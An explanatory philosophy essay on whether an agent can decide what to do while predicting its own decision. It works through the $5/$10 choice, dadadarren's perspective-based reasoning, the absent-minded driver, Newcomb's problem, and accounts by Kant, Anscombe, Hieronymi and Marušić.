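# Whether an agent can decide what to do and predict its own decision in one line of reasoning

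## Deciding what to do and predicting what one will do

Deliberation is reasoning that compares the actions open to the reasoner and ends in a decision. Mechanistic analysis is working out what an agent will do from how its body, brain or program works, as an outside observer would. People mostly deliberate about their own actions and use mechanistic analysis for engines, the weather and occasionally other people. But a person is also a physical system, so she could in principle analyze herself this way.

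Philosophers have long disagreed about what happens when someone tries to predict her own decision while making it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, traces the dispute to Kant, who held that one can view the same action as a natural event with causes or from a perspective of freedom. Since the 1970s some decision theorists have defended the more specific claim that someone cannot predict what she will do while she is deciding what to do. Researchers who study artificial agents have encountered a version of the problem too, because a program may be able to reason about its own source code.

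### One choice, worked out twice

Suppose that a woman called Ruth has a $5 note and a $10 note in front of her. She may take one of them, and money is all she cares about in the matter. The choice comes from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. Ruth also has something that most people lack: a computer model of her own brain, built from detailed scans, with a long record of getting her small choices right. (A forum post, *two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, adds brain scans to the same choice in a similar way.)

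First she deliberates. If she takes the five she will have $5, and if she takes the ten she will have $10. Ten is more, so she takes the ten. This takes her about a second. She assumes that she can take either note and that what she ends up with depends on which one she takes. She does not need to know anything about her neurons or have a view on which note she is going to pick.

The notes are now put back, and she runs the model instead. She enters the present state of her brain and the scene in front of her, and the computer calculates forward until the simulated hand takes the ten. This time she assumed that her brain works in regular ways, that the model captures the ones that matter, and that she entered the starting state correctly. The calculation includes her liking for money as a fact about her, just like her reflexes. There is one output, and nothing in the run corresponds to a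 second note that she could have taken. *Should VS Would and Newcomb's Paradox*, a forum post on the two approaches, describes the decision-maker as the analyser when deciding and the thing analysed when predicting.

Both runs end at the ten, but Ruth has made a decision only in the run where she deliberates. When she reads the computer's output, she gains a self-prediction, which is a belief about her own future action, and she still has to decide which note to take. In a more everyday example from Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a player may predict that she will lose a match or decide to throw it. She expects to lose in both cases, but she bases the prediction on evidence about her opponent and the decision on reasons for losing.

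### The terms

An option is an action the agent takes to be available in the present decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports a common, stricter view on which the agent must also have direct control of an option, so that she can adopt it at will and immediately. Taking the ten meets this requirement, but taking the ten and then spending it sensibly over a month does not, because it needs further choices later. Neither definition settles whether an action is still an option for an agent who is convinced she will not take it, and much of the dispute depends on that question.

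A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the idea with a speaker who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will live until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) uses the term "option-credences" for the credences an agent has, while deliberating, about what she will do. If Ruth is still undecided but 97% confident that she will take the ten, she has an option-credence of 0.97.

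Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not 0.

Suppose Ruth's credence that she will take the five is 0.03, and her credence that she will take the five and end up with $5 is also 0.03. Then her probability of ending up with $5, given that she takes the five, is 0.03/0.03 = 1, as expected. The proviso that her credence in taking the five can't be zero will matter shortly.

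The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the plain case, each action has only one possible outcome, so its expected utility is the value of that outcome. But suppose the ten might be a worthless forgery, and Ruth's credence that it is genuine is 0.7. Counting one unit per dollar, taking the ten then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is still higher than the 5 she would get from taking the five. If her credence that the ten is genuine falls below one half, taking the five has the higher expected utility.

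Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in that average. Evidential decision theory scores an action by how good things are likely to be, given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory scores an action by what it is likely to bring about. A coin of unknown bias illustrates the difference, since one toss landing heads is evidence that the next will land heads but does not cause it to. The two rules agree for most everyday choices, but they can differ when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. The most famous example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has set the prizes based on its forecast of the choice.

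Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from fatalism and predictability, with which it is easily confused. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Ruth's model does not support fatalism, since in the simulation the ten ends up in her hand because of what goes on in her brain, including her weighing of the notes. Nor does determinism imply predictability, because a deterministic world may be far too complicated for anyone inside it to forecast, while parts of a world that is not deterministic may be very regular. So Ruth's model could be reliable even if determinism is false, and determinism would not guarantee that anyone could build such a model.

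The last term is embedded agent, meaning an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant explain it through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Alexei can compare two moves as inputs to the game, but Emmy's choice between two actions is itself a fact about her environment, and only one of the actions will occur. Ruth at her computer is in Emmy's position, because her reading of the output is an event in the brain whose behaviour she is trying to forecast.

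### Four things that "combining" can mean

People who argue over whether deliberation and prediction are compatible do not always have the same thesis in mind. In a reply to Hájek, the philosopher Katia Vavova observes that Hájek takes the thesis to be about having any credences in one's options, while she takes it to be that a deliberator should not take into account evidence about what she is likely to do. One could accept either thesis and reject the other, so it helps to focus on what Ruth does with her computer's output.

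She might **hold the prediction while deciding**. She has read the output and believes it, but she compares the notes on their merits without using it. Hieronymi describes someone whose close friend confidently tells her that she will adopt a child. She trusts the friend and admits that she will adopt, but she has not yet made this momentous decision. Rabinowicz considers a more cautious view, in which one part of the mind forms beliefs and another makes choices. The prediction is available to the first part but screened off from the second, and the person can switch between them. Whether such a person holds the prediction while deciding is partly a matter of how we describe her, since the prediction is available to her but not to the part of her that chooses.

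She might **use the prediction as evidence about outside circumstances**. Suppose the computer unexpectedly predicts that she will take the five. Ruth knows that few things would lead her to do this, and that the most likely is a flaw in the ten that she has seen but not yet consciously noticed. Her credence that the ten is genuine drops from 0.7 to 0.4. If it stays there whichever note she imagines taking, the expected utility of the ten is now 4, and the five is the better bet. Similarly, in medical examples where a disease and a habit have a common cause, someone who foresees that she will indulge the habit learns something about her health, even if the habit itself is harmless.

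A third possibility is to **use the prediction as a premise when comparing options**. Often the prediction is about a later action, not the one being decided on. Professor Procrastinate, a stock figure in these discussions, foresees that he will never write a review he has good reason to write, and he has to decide whether that bears on accepting the invitation. In a more hopeful example from Hieronymi, a whistle-blower comes forward partly because she is confident that her resolve will hold. White (2020), in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, asks whether a person can treat her own likely choices as given without disowning them. He argues that the worry behind this question is legitimate but does not rule out the practice altogether.

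An agent can also predict the same action she is deciding on. In that case, Ruth reasons from "I am going to take the ten" as she tries to work out what the five is worth. This is much stranger than what Procrastinate does. According to Rabinowicz, most of those who say that deliberation excludes prediction mean this only about the action the agent is currently choosing.

Finally, she might **be certain of the prediction**. Certainty is a matter of degree of belief and can go with any of the uses above, but it deserves separate treatment because some arguments apply only to it. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent gives none of her present options a probability of exactly 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all. (Isaac Levi, the best-known defender of the view that deliberation excludes prediction, protested in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out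 Prediction* that even the weak thesis, so worded, is too strong and in fact false.)

Ruth could calculate what would follow from taking the five if her credence in taking it were 0.03, or even one in a million. The last step to certainty that she won't take it could matter, because at zero the ratio becomes 0/0, which has no value, and an evidential decision theorist who relies on the ratio cannot score the five. Demski and Garrabrant raise this objection to the usual way of calculating expected utility. The problem may be avoidable. Rabinowicz allows that an agent might have a conditional probability given A even though she gives A a probability of zero, in which case the ratio does not fully define conditional probability. The causal decision theorist's formula also avoids the problem, since it does not divide by the probability of the action.

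Being certain of an outcome also differs from thinking it beyond one's influence. In Hieronymi's example, a patient has a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming terminal, and nothing the patient decides will change the odds. The patient is uncertain of the outcome but cannot influence it. If Ruth trusts her computer completely, she is certain that she will take the ten, but she may still think that whether she takes it depends on her.

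### Three ways it could go wrong

The claim that combining the two is unsafe is just as ambiguous. It can mean that Ruth ends up with a contradiction, the wrong note, or a forecast that does not come true. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Ruth concludes from the computer's output that she will take the ten and leave the five. She then supposes, as deliberation requires, that she takes the five. If she keeps the forecast as a premise, she is assuming both that she takes the five and that she does not. These assumptions cannot both be true, and in classical logic anything follows from such a contradiction. *Should VS Would and Newcomb's Paradox* warns of this outcome. This problem differs from the 0/0 above, where she has no answer about the five, because a contradiction lets her derive every answer. The contradiction need not lead her to a worse choice, since she may notice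 it, give up on the reasoning and pick up the ten.

A worse choice is one that serves the agent's aims less well than another option would, judged by the information she has, so leaving a genuine ten because of good evidence that it was forged would only be bad luck. The LessWrong wiki's *5-and-10*, an entry on the choice between the two notes, gives a line of reasoning that does lead to a worse choice. Suppose I take the five. I know that I always go for more money, so the five must be more money, and therefore I should take it. This resembles the sensible inference about the forged ten, since in both cases Ruth reasons from her own behaviour to the worth of the notes. But in the forgery case she had an actual forecast that she would take the five and a reason to connect it with a flaw in the paper, whereas here she has only supposed that she takes it, and she trusts her own judgement over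 the numbers printed on the notes. A person would hardly make this mistake, but a program that looks for proofs about its own behaviour can reach the same bad choice by logically correct steps. If Ruth did reason this way, and her computer had forecast that she would take the five, the forecast would be true.

A prediction can be false even when the agent chooses well and has consistent beliefs. Suppose the scans date from a morning when Ruth was half asleep, and the computer shows her absent-mindedly picking up the five. She reads this, wakes up properly and takes the ten. The forecast was wrong because she read it. To avoid this kind of error, she would need a forecast that stays correct after she has reacted to it, which is known as a fixed point. One commenter on *Should VS Would and Newcomb's Paradox* objects that some systems have no fixed point, even in a completely deterministic universe.

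Forecasts can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether anyone reads them. Small errors about the starting state may grow until the forecast is useless, and a forecaster inside the world has limited computing power. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, formulates the more surprising claim that the freedom to choose can itself make some of an agent's actions unpredictable, even to someone who knows everything about her and her situation, and even if she does not decide at random.

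## The argument that the two kinds of reasoning must never be mixed

One response to these dangers is to keep deliberation and mechanistic analysis apart altogether. *Should VS Would and Newcomb’s Paradox* defends this rule. Its author, who posts on the forum LessWrong as dadadarren, holds that nobody should switch between the two within a single argument. The post is short and leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

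1. Someone who deliberates treats herself as the one doing the analysis, and assumes that she could take any of several actions.
2. Someone who analyses an agent mechanistically treats the agent as part of the environment. The analysis has a single output, which is the action the agent will take.
3. If the analysis is correct, the agent's other actions never happen.
4. To deliberate, she has to work out what would follow from each action, including the ones that never happen.
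5. If she keeps the output of the analysis as a premise while she does this, she is asking for the outcome of an action that, by her own premises, she does not take. This is a contradiction, and anything follows from it.
6. So she must not mix mechanistic analysis of herself with deliberation.

The argument first goes wrong at the "if" in step 5. Ruth believes that she will take the ten, but she can set that belief aside when she asks what she would get by taking the five, just as someone who knows it is raining can ask what she would be doing on a dry day. Deciding exactly which beliefs to set aside can be hard, especially for a program that reasons about itself, but a person choosing between two banknotes does it easily. The argument also requires Ruth to be certain of her forecast. If she is only 97% confident that she will take the ten, she can suppose that she takes the five without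 contradicting anything she believes.

Step 6 also goes further than step 5 allows. The contradiction arises only when an agent uses a forecast as a fixed premise while evaluating an action that the forecast excludes. Ruth did not do this when she treated a surprising forecast as evidence that the ten was forged.

### Why people don't run into the contradiction

People predict their own choices fairly often without ending up believing everything. dadadarren's explanation is that a person who has worked out what she will do typically doesn't go on to deliberate, and if she does, she ignores the forecast and compares all her options. On this account, people know intuitively not to mix prediction and deliberation, at least where the conflict is obvious.

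The second reason fairly describes Ruth with two genuine notes. But we would expect the same if she were only setting the forecast aside while she thinks about the five, which requires no general ban. The first reason is less convincing, because a person who has read a forecast of her choice still has to make the choice. Neither reason applies to people who use a forecast and do better as a result.

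dadadarren does allow someone to decide what to do now while predicting what she will do later. *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT* (2023), a defence of causal decision theory, gives the example of a stranded traveller whose driver asks whether he will pay once they reach town. In answering, the traveller predicts what he will do later and does not yet decide whether to pay. But if he can commit himself in advance, he has a decision to make now, and he can analyse his later self in making it. Similarly, if Ruth learns from her model that she will be half asleep tomorrow morning and grab the five, she can ask a friend tonight to remove it. The ban therefore applies only to analysing the same choice one is currently making.

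### Perspective as a starting point

The ban rests on a more general view, which dadadarren calls perspective-based reasoning. *Anthropics and Embedded Agency* sets it out in three theses. The first is that thinking from a perspective is more basic than thinking from no perspective. The second is that a perspective is primitive, so a reasoner has to take it as given, like an axiom, and can't derive it. The third is that reasoning from different perspectives must not be mixed, just as a mathematician should not combine theorems from two axiom systems.

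An example of the second thesis is that Ruth can simply tell which body out of billions is hers, without first noticing something special about it. According to *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT*, any physical study has to start from the perspective of something that interacts with the thing studied, so whoever occupies that perspective falls outside the study. The post compares the decision-maker to a Plinko board, in which a ball falls through rows of pegs into one of several slots. An observer might predict the slot, but it would be absurd to say that the board decides where the ball goes. The post claims that the same holds when the observer studies a computer or a brain, so "deciding" makes sense only from the inside. Ruth would then be in the same position as Alexei, the video-game player who never has to think about himself, and dadadarren regards this as a strength of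 the view.

An early statement of the rule, *Sleeping Beauty Problem, Anthropic Principle and Perspective Reasoning*, illustrates it with the sentence "I'm a man", which is true when the author says it and false when his wife does. This is a good reason not to change speakers halfway through an argument, but the couple can still share the information by using his name. Ruth can do something similar with her computer's output. The model shows that a certain brain will produce a certain hand movement, and by dadadarren's own account she can simply tell that the brain is hers. So she can infer that she will take the ten, even if her perspective is primitive.

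To block this inference, dadadarren needs the further premise that first-person reasoning has to presuppose free will, and states it in the comments on *Should VS Would and Newcomb's Paradox*. *Against Boltzmann Brain* argues for believing in a demanding kind of free will, on which physics cannot fully explain a person's behaviour even in principle. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that random fluctuations have assembled, with false memories. Anyone who thinks she is one has no reason to trust the physics that led her to think so. The post claims that people who believe physics fully explains their thoughts are in a similar position. For example, a program could return "1+1=3", check that it had run correctly, and return the same answer again.

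Several commenters replied that physical processes differ in how far we should trust them. Some produce beliefs that match the world, and evolution and learning can explain why brains often do. This seems right. A pocket calculator is entirely physical, and we trust its sums because of how it works. In any case, Ruth only needs it to be true that she would take the five if she decided to, and that can be true even if her choice has a physical explanation.

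Others doubted that a perspective should count as primitive. JBlack, commenting on *Don't Use the "God's-Eye View" in Anthropic Problems* (dadadarren, 2021), objected that if everything about oneself, including one's past observations, needs no explanation, then nothing does. A reader of the 2023 post thought we should keep trying to find out how perspectives relate to one another and which physical structures give rise to them. The author admitted to having a hard time making the theory look convincing.

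The ban may not depend on this thesis, however. Gao (2018) defends a very similar position in *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*. Gao suggests that readers who believe in objective reasoning, which belongs to no perspective, can still accept that it should not be mixed with reasoning from a perspective. But they would then need another reason to accept the ban.

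### The absent-minded driver

The ban also has consequences for probability. In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam describes a person who wakes up as one of seven duplicates, each with hair of a different colour. Until she looks in a mirror, she doesn't know which duplicate she is. Her credences about her hair colour are self-locating, because they concern her own place in a world whose general layout she already knows.

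dadadarren holds that self-locating credences are invalid, and applies this to the absent-minded driver, a case that *The Absent-Minded Driver* credits to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver passes intersection X and then, if he continues, intersection Y. Exiting at X pays 0, exiting at Y pays 4, and continuing past both pays 1. He cannot tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. Since he can't plan to do different things at X and Y, he chooses a single probability p of continuing. His expected payoff is

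4p(1 − p) + p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he arrives at an intersection and wonders which one it is. If his credence that "here is X" is α, his expected payoff seems to be

α[4p(1 − p) + p²] + (1 − α)[4(1 − p) + p].

He always reaches X, and he reaches Y with probability p, so a natural value for α is 1/(1 + p). If he holds α fixed while choosing the best p, and requires that α equal 1/(1 + p) for the p he chooses, he gets p = 4/9 and α = 9/13. But he knew all along that he would reach an intersection, and the new policy averages about 1.19 per trip, compared with 1.33 for the original plan.

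dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, blames the question "what is the probability that here is X?". The word "here" makes sense only from the driver's seat. To treat the location as unknown and spread probabilities over it, the driver has to look at the road from above. The question therefore mixes two perspectives, and the formula containing α is meaningless. Continuing with probability 2/3 is still fine, since that is a decision and not a credence about where he is.

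A second version has three intersections. Exiting pays 7 at the first, 0 at the second and 22 at the third, and driving past all three pays 2. Always exiting earns 7, and continuing with probability 1/2 earns 6.5 on average. But if the driver weights the intersections by how often he finds himself at each, continuing with probability 1/2 appears to be worth

(4/7 × 6.5) + (2/7 × 6) + (1/7 × 12) = 50/7,

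or about 7.14, which is better than always exiting. dadadarren points out that no driver could ever average this amount per trip. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, who proposed the example, also recommend always exiting, on the grounds that the driver can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage. dadadarren finds that explanation ad hoc.

Two commenters on dadadarren's post explained the error more simply, as double counting. Measure ran the first version many times with p = 4/9 and found that the driver does make 9/13 of his decisions at X, so α corresponds to something real. However, a trip that reaches Y includes two decisions, and the formula counts its payoff at both. JBlack added that the formula would suit a different game, in which a lottery assigns several drivers to the intersections and each of them collects the winnings. dadadarren replied that the probabilities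 in the lottery are not self-locating. But double counting explains the error in both versions without ruling out the driver's question, so the case gives the ban little support.

### Two forecasts of one event

Another objection arose from Newcomb's problem, which dadadarren regards as an illegitimate mixture of the two approaches. A predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the person to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Dadadarren says that taking both boxes is better from the inside, since the contents are already settled, but that being someone who takes one box is better from the outside. In dadadarren's view, both analyses are correct as long as they are not mixed.

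A commenter on *Should VS Would and Newcomb's Paradox* replied that the person choosing and an observer watching cannot both be correct if their predictions differ. Suppose both are confident in the predictor. The person takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty, as the observer expected. If the person had predicted anything else, that prediction was wrong.

dadadarren answered that the two people make no conflicting forecasts. The person never expected the closed box to be full, only to end up $1,000 richer by taking both, whatever it contained. Where they differ is over counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened otherwise. The person thinks, "If I had taken only the closed box, I would have left with nothing." The observer thinks that if the person had been the sort to take one box, it would have held a million. The commenter was not satisfied, and asked whether any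 real decision remains if the contents are fixed and the predictor is right.

The reply does remove the contradiction, because the two counterfactuals start from different suppositions. One changes the person's action and keeps the boxes' contents fixed, while the other changes the person, and the contents change accordingly. But this is a problem for the ban, because both are claims about the same world and dadadarren asserts both. If dadadarren can do this without contradiction, a person facing the boxes can too. She still needs to know which claim should guide her choice, and keeping them apart doesn't help her decide. Another commenter called both analyses incomplete and the outsider's "less wrong", because the first-person argument ignores what the person knows about the predictor.

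### Three readings of the ban

How plausible the ban is depends on what "must not mix" means. On a strong reading, no consistent line of thought can contain both a forecast of an action and a comparison of that action with its alternatives. This reading needs a premise that makes "I will not take the five" incompatible with "I could take the five". If deliberation had to presuppose the demanding kind of free will, that would provide one. Another route is to assume that claims from different perspectives can never be premises in the same argument. Without a premise of this kind, Ruth can believe the forecast and still think that she would take the five if she decided to.

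On a middle reading, the claim is only that some inferences are invalid. Ruth must not suppose that she takes the five while still being certain that she takes the ten, and then draw conclusions about what the five is worth. This follows from steps 3 to 5 and requires no view about free will or about whether perspectives are primitive. It is the best supported of the three readings, but it restricts only one step in reasoning and leaves Ruth free to use forecasts in other ways.

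On a weak reading, the argument is only that mixing the two kinds of reasoning is useless. This assumes that the agent learns nothing new about her options from a forecast. That is true when both notes are genuine and Ruth knows it, but it was false when the forecast led her to suspect a forgery, which made the five the better choice. A useless forecast does no harm if she still deliberates. If she just reads it and waits for her hand to move, it may not move, because the model's prediction that she would take the ten depended on her weighing the two notes.

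## Two standpoints or two questions

Ruth still has a choice to make after she reads her forecast. Kantians and their critics agree on this but explain it differently. Kantians hold that prediction and decision belong to two standpoints, which a person can take one at a time but not together. Hieronymi holds that they answer two different questions, and that a person may use her answer to one when she considers the other. The dispute is mainly about outright belief, where the agent has no doubt about what she will do. Probabilities short of certainty raise further problems.

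### Acting under the idea of freedom

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant allowed that someone with enough insight into a person's character and circumstances could calculate her conduct as reliably as an eclipse. But he also thought that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom". Someone asking what to do has to treat the answer as up to her, whatever she believes about the causes of her behaviour. According to Hieronymi, Kant reconciled these claims by arguing that science cannot investigate the activity of the rational will. Modern Kantians often drop that doctrine but keep the two standpoints.

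Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, imagines a person who knows that a device in her brain is programming everything she thinks and does today. She decides to work, then realises the device made her decide this. She rebels and decides to go shopping, then realises the device made her do that too. Second-guessing the device will stop her from deciding anything, so Korsgaard concludes that she must ignore it and choose as if she were free.

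This is a good objection to making a decision by guessing what the device will produce. But the person could still believe that the device controls her, make no use of that belief, and choose. The example therefore supports a rule about which considerations to base a decision on, but it does not show that she has to give up the belief, or stop being aware of it, while she decides.

### Knowing an action by deciding on it

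Another argument for keeping the two apart concerns how people know what they will do. Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, claimed that if a man predicts his own actions with certainty from past experience, he implies that they are to some degree involuntary, "the effect of causes outside his own control". This seems too strong, because Ruth's model includes her weighing of the two notes, so if she trusts it, she is not treating her reach for the ten as a reflex.

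Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished more carefully between estimating what one will do and expressing an intention to do it. Someone who says "I am going to lose" as an estimate needs evidence that losing is likely. If she is expressing an intention, her grounds are reasons for wanting to lose. Anscombe also held that people have practical knowledge of what they are intentionally doing, meaning that they know it without observing themselves. Someone making tea does not have to watch her hands to find out what she is doing. Anscombe explicitly claimed this only for present actions, but later philosophers, including David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, made beliefs about future actions central to their accounts.

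In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler base a modern defence of the Kantian idea on this distinction. They imagine someone with an 80 per cent chance of winning a marathon place in a lottery and, if she wins one, an 80 per cent chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but she can't treat them the same way. She can decide to run if she gets a place, but "I'll run if I run" is not a decision. When she predicts an election, her reasoning should reflect facts that do not depend on it, whereas when she decides to run the marathon, the reasoning itself is meant to settle that she will. They therefore think that predicting what is up to us is a mistake and an evasion of responsibility.

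They still want her to take the 20 per cent chance of dropping out as a sign of how hard the project is, and to respond by training properly or by spending the final week watching inspiring films about runners. They also deny that deciding always gives her knowledge of what she will do. Someone who does a long calculation correctly may still not know the answer if she has good evidence that she often makes mistakes. Similarly, evidence that she might not run can prevent the runner from knowing that she will. But then evidence about her own behaviour affects what she can claim to know about it, even though she is the one deciding. It is hard to see why she could not also use that evidence to predict what she will do.

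### Whether I will and whether to

Hieronymi explains the difference by appeal to two questions instead of two standpoints. In her example of the lost match, the evidence bears on whether the player will lose. The player could ask this about anyone, and settling it gives her a belief. The player's reasons for losing bear on whether to lose, which isn't a question about a person in the same way. She can't settle it on another player's behalf, and when she settles it for herself she forms an intention.

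Hieronymi adapts a case that she credits to Korsgaard to show that neither answer can replace the other. Neuroscientists can control a volunteer's thoughts through a chip they have implanted in her brain. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. This belief won't make her walk. If the scientists want her to walk intentionally, and not just to move her legs for her, they have to make her decide to walk. She will then decide because something seems to her to favour walking, such as the fresh air, and not because of the evidence that she is going to walk.

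A Kantian could agree with everything so far. But the volunteer might also reason that the scientists are going to make her walk anyway and she would rather not wait around, so she will go now. Her prediction is then one of her reasons for deciding. Similarly, a tennis player who expects to lose might throw the match to save her strength. These cases count against the blanket ban on mixing the two kinds of reasoning, because each person sensibly combines them in a single short argument.

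### Certain and impervious

Kantians can allow predictions into decision-making and still defend the narrower claim that someone can't be certain of an action while deciding, from the same point of view, whether to do it. Hieronymi calls this the "target claim" in *Decision and Prediction* (2026), the handout for a talk on the same argument. The argument for it is that someone deciding whether to walk must consider both walking and not walking. She must therefore regard the future as open, and she can't regard it as both open and certain.

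Hieronymi has two replies. The first is that a person can answer a yes-or-no question without taking both answers seriously. People can settle whether twice two is four without imagining that it isn't, and a parent can decide to reassure her child without picturing a future in which she doesn't. This reply helps more with easy choices than with hard ones, where a person may need to think in detail about each alternative.

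The second reply is more important. An outcome is impervious to someone's efforts if nothing she decides will affect it. Our eventual death is certain and impervious, and it makes sense to plan around it instead of deciding whether to die. But an outcome can be impervious without being certain, like the course of the patient's genetic condition. It is just as pointless to decide whether the condition will become terminal. So deciding is pointless in these cases because the outcome is impervious, not because it is certain.

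Ruth's taking the ten is certain, but it is not impervious to her decision. She is sure that she will take it because she is sure that she will decide to. To decide, she only needs to regard the future as open in the sense that it depends on her decision, and she can do that while being certain what she will decide. If she planned around having the ten as she might plan around her eventual death, as something that will happen whatever she decides, she would be wrong about how she will come to have it.

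### Has she already decided?

A Kantian might answer that Ruth is certain only because she has already decided. She knows that ten is more than five and that she wants more money. If she concludes from this that she will take the ten, she has chosen it. Her certainty is then practical knowledge, which results from the decision, so she was never both certain and undecided.

Hieronymi grants that this often happens. A close friend predicts a person's choices by thinking about the reasons that will move her. If the person tries to predict her own choice in the same way, she goes over the same reasons and may end up deciding. A better test is a case where she gets the prediction from someone else. In the adoption example, the woman trusts her friend's prediction but does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. According to the Kantian, she would have to suspend her trust in her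 friend in order to decide. Hieronymi thinks that, on the contrary, the woman should become more impressed by how well her friend knows her as she comes to see the reasons for adopting. Ruth's computer gives her the same kind of forecast, since she can read the output without going through the reasoning that produced it.

Hieronymi also imagines paying the neuroscientists to make sure she decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One morning she notices the cold weather and the warm coffee, loses her resolve, and decides to stay on the couch. She is still confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk". She may have decided to walk when she paid the fee, but she abandoned that decision on the couch and was still certain she would walk. It would be odd for her to intend to stay in all morning while being sure that she won't, but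 not if she has decided only to stay put for now. On that reading, she is still certain of a decision she has not made.

Another objection is that people in these cases are only conditionally certain. A whistle-blower may be sure that her resolve will hold if she comes forward, without being sure that she will come forward. This fairly describes some cases, but the friend's prediction about the adoption is unconditional. The whistle-blower also needs only conditional certainty to use a prediction about herself as a reason for coming forward.

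These cases work only if the person keeps thinking, for the same reason that Ruth can't just wait for her hand to move. While she deliberates, the woman can be certain that she will adopt, but she can't substitute that certainty for deliberation.

### When the forecast and the resolve disagree

Unlike the people in all of these cases, Professor Procrastinate does not expect to do what he has good reason to do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made him famous in a debate about whether people's future failings affect what they ought to do now. He has been invited to review a book. It would be best to accept and write the review, and worst to accept and never write it. He knows that if he accepted, he would never write it. Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, who hold that he should decline because of what he would in fact do if he accepted. Possibilists hold that he should accept because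 he could accept and write the review.

Suppose Procrastinate's review would be worth 10, a less qualified colleague's 6, and a promised review that never arrives 0. If he is certain that he won't write the review, accepting is worth 0 and declining is worth 6. If he thinks he might write it, accepting has the higher expected utility only if he puts the chance above 60 per cent.

Procrastinate and the whistle-blower both use predictions about themselves in deciding what to do, and there is nothing wrong with the whistle-blower's reasoning. Hieronymi therefore concludes that the problem lies in what Procrastinate predicts. His evidence suggests that he won't write the review, but his reasons for acting favor writing it. Hieronymi regards this mismatch as ordinary weakness of will.

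Hieronymi considers several responses to such a mismatch. The best is usually to change the prediction, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. Procrastinate could bet someone that he will finish the review on time. He could also resist the prediction and accept the invitation with fresh determination, but this would be irresponsible given what he knows about himself. Resistance makes more sense for Oedipus, who hears from the oracle that he will kill his father. His resolve not to do so never weakens, so the Fates have to deceive him into it. If Procrastinate has no way of changing the prediction, he should decline. He then gives up the best outcome but avoids the bad decision he foresaw.

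However, predicting failure does not always favour the second-best option. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* gives the example of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. He thinks that if he goes in to confess, he will probably leave without saying a word. Confessing may be important enough that he should go in anyway.

None of these people has to deny that the later choice is theirs. Jean-Paul Sartre called such denial bad faith. White's example is a man who has just come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. When a friend suggests saving it, he agrees this would be better but says he is only predicting what he will do. He speculates about his own conduct when he is the one who has to decide. In Hieronymi's reading, Sartre also describes the reverse mistake, in which a gambler decides to quit and expects the decision to hold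 without further effort.

### Promising against the evidence

*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) raises a harder problem for people who take their own track record seriously. Suppose someone decides to quit smoking and knows that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they succeed. She has no reason to think she is different from them. Believing she will never smoke again would go against her evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, her decision does not seem serious. She can't sincerely tell her family that she has given up, and it is unclear why she would move her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. The same problem arises for a couple who know the divorce rate and promise to stay together for life.

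Marušić rejects the principle that we should never believe something when we have evidence that it may well be false, but only for actions that are up to us. In his sense, an action is up to someone if she could fail to do it only by ceasing to try. He sets aside outside interference, such as a spouse who leaves. Quitting smoking is up to the smoker, but getting into Yale Law School is not up to the applicant, who could try as hard as possible and still be rejected. Someone with good enough reasons to commit herself to an action that is up to her should believe that she will do it. A smoker's doctor has the same evidence as the smoker but no such decision to make, and should doubt that she will quit. Marušić (2013) defends promises on similar grounds in *Promising against the Evidence*.

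D'Cruz (2015), in *Promising to Try*, objects that responsible people in this position typically promise only to try. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, replies that such a promise misrepresents a choice as a matter of luck. On his definition, promising to try doesn't help much either. If the smoker can fail only by ceasing to try, then a promise to keep trying commits her to the same thing as a promise to quit, and her evidence counts equally against both. If she promises to try only for a while, she has promised much less.

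The more serious problem is with Marušić's claim that someone who predicts her own action treats it as if it were not up to her. White discusses a person who would like to call her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel once they are talking. She does not deny that she will be responsible for what she says, only that she can settle it now, because she expects to abandon any resolution she makes before the call. This seems right, and it fits Marušić's own definition. Speaking kindly is up to her, because she would succeed if she kept trying. She also has good evidence that she will stop trying, and she can believe both without contradiction. Hieronymi likewise thinks that evidence of weakness can both help with planning and support a prediction.

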